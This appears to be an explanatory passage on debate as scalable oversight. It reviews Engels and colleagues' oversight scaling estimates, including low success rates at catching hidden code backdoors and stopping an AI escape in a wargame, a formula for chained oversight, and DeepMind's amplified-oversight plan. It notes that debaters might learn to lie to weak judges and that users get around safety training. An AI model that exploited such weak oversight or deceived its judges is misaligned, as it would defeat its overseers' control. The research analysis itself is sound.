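Buhl and colleagues assume a model that is only slightly superhuman. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the ability gap between judge and debaters grows. They measured the general ability of models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site that calculates the ratings from people's preferences between answers. They also gave each model separate ratings for judging debates and for arguing in them.

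The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, capability made little difference to either role. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests a good judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's. At that gap, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

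| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate means that debate gives the judge almost no useful information at this gap. The problem is probably a weak judge rather than more misleading debaters, since the debaters' ratings barely changed with ability. This fits the later finding that the weakest model judges gained little from debate or lost accuracy.

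The 51.7% figure comes from lines fitted to few questions and to models that are now old. Engels and colleagues also told the debaters which side to take and didn't train them, so the experiment can't show what debaters would learn to do to a weak judge.

### Each generation overseeing the next

If one large gap is too wide, developers could cross it in smaller steps, with each model helping to oversee the next, as in recursive reward modelling. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and treat each step as a game that the overseer has to win. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that all n steps succeed is

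p = [1 / (1 + 10^((d/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

Here d is the total gap in general ability, and a is the overseer's advantage in the game against an equally capable opponent, both in Elo points. The table shows the result for d = 800 and a = 400.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
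| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but all of them must succeed, so adding steps eventually makes the chain less reliable. Here the best choice is four steps, and the chain still fails two times out of three. If the overseer has no advantage, splitting the gap doesn't help, since a single step succeeds 1.0% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 0.8% of the time. Chains are therefore better suited to tasks where overseeing is easier than deceiving.

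Even a reliable step becomes risky if developers repeat it often enough. If oversight has a 95% chance of succeeding for each new generation, the chance that it has succeeded every time falls below half by the fourteenth generation.

The formula doesn't fit training through debate very well. Training averages over many thousands of verdicts, so one wrong verdict doesn't mean losing control of a whole generation of models. The formula also treats the steps as independent, whereas a model trained on its predecessor's verdicts could inherit the same blind spots. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors accumulate or cancel out. The calculation is more useful for showing how quickly small risks add up than for predicting whether oversight would succeed at every step of a real chain.

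### Amplified oversight as a company's plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to very capable AI, which they thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. One part of it is "amplified oversight", which aims to give feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the model's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to think about it.

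Shah and colleagues use debate as their main example and present it as the last in a series of methods: people demonstrate a task, then rate the model's attempts, then rate them with the help of critiques, and finally hear the critiques challenged too. Shah and colleagues leave open how much of the judging people would do themselves.

Shah and colleagues use amplified oversight only against flawed rewards. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, and to address that, they want to find the unusual situations in which the model needs extra training. In case training fails, they also plan to monitor the model and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted employee. The UK AISI sketch proposes to get further with debate by retraining the model continuously and keeping the stakes low.

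In an online discussion of the plan, a commenter called amplified oversight "RLHF with extra steps" and argued that it assumes alignment from the start, because the debaters and the judge would have to want the truth. The reply was that the debaters only have to want to win, because the designers choose a game in which honesty is the winning strategy. The theorems assume that the debaters are capable, not that they have good goals. The judge does have to want the truth, but that seemed reasonable to expect of a person.

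The commenter accepted this for human judges but not for models. In its plan, Google DeepMind suggests using the previous, already aligned generation as the judge. The commenter doubted that any existing model was fully aligned and expected each generation to be at most as well aligned as the one before. The respondent answered that alignment could improve or worsen between generations, because a stronger model might also be better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave. The two also disagreed about whether RLHF works today. The commenter thought it only covers up problems, citing how easily users can get around a model's safety training.

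The reply is right about the debaters' goals, but it also includes the concession that many of the theorems show only that honesty is always a winning strategy, not that it is the only one. If lying can also win, training might produce debaters that lie. Debate can fairly be called "RLHF with extra steps" because it changes only how the reward is produced, but the extra step did improve training in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment.

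There is little public evidence that companies train their products this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case at a frontier laboratory, and the automated checks that OpenAI uses in training are closer to a critic than to a debate between copies. Companies don't publish all their training methods, so some may be using debate or trained critics without disclosing it.
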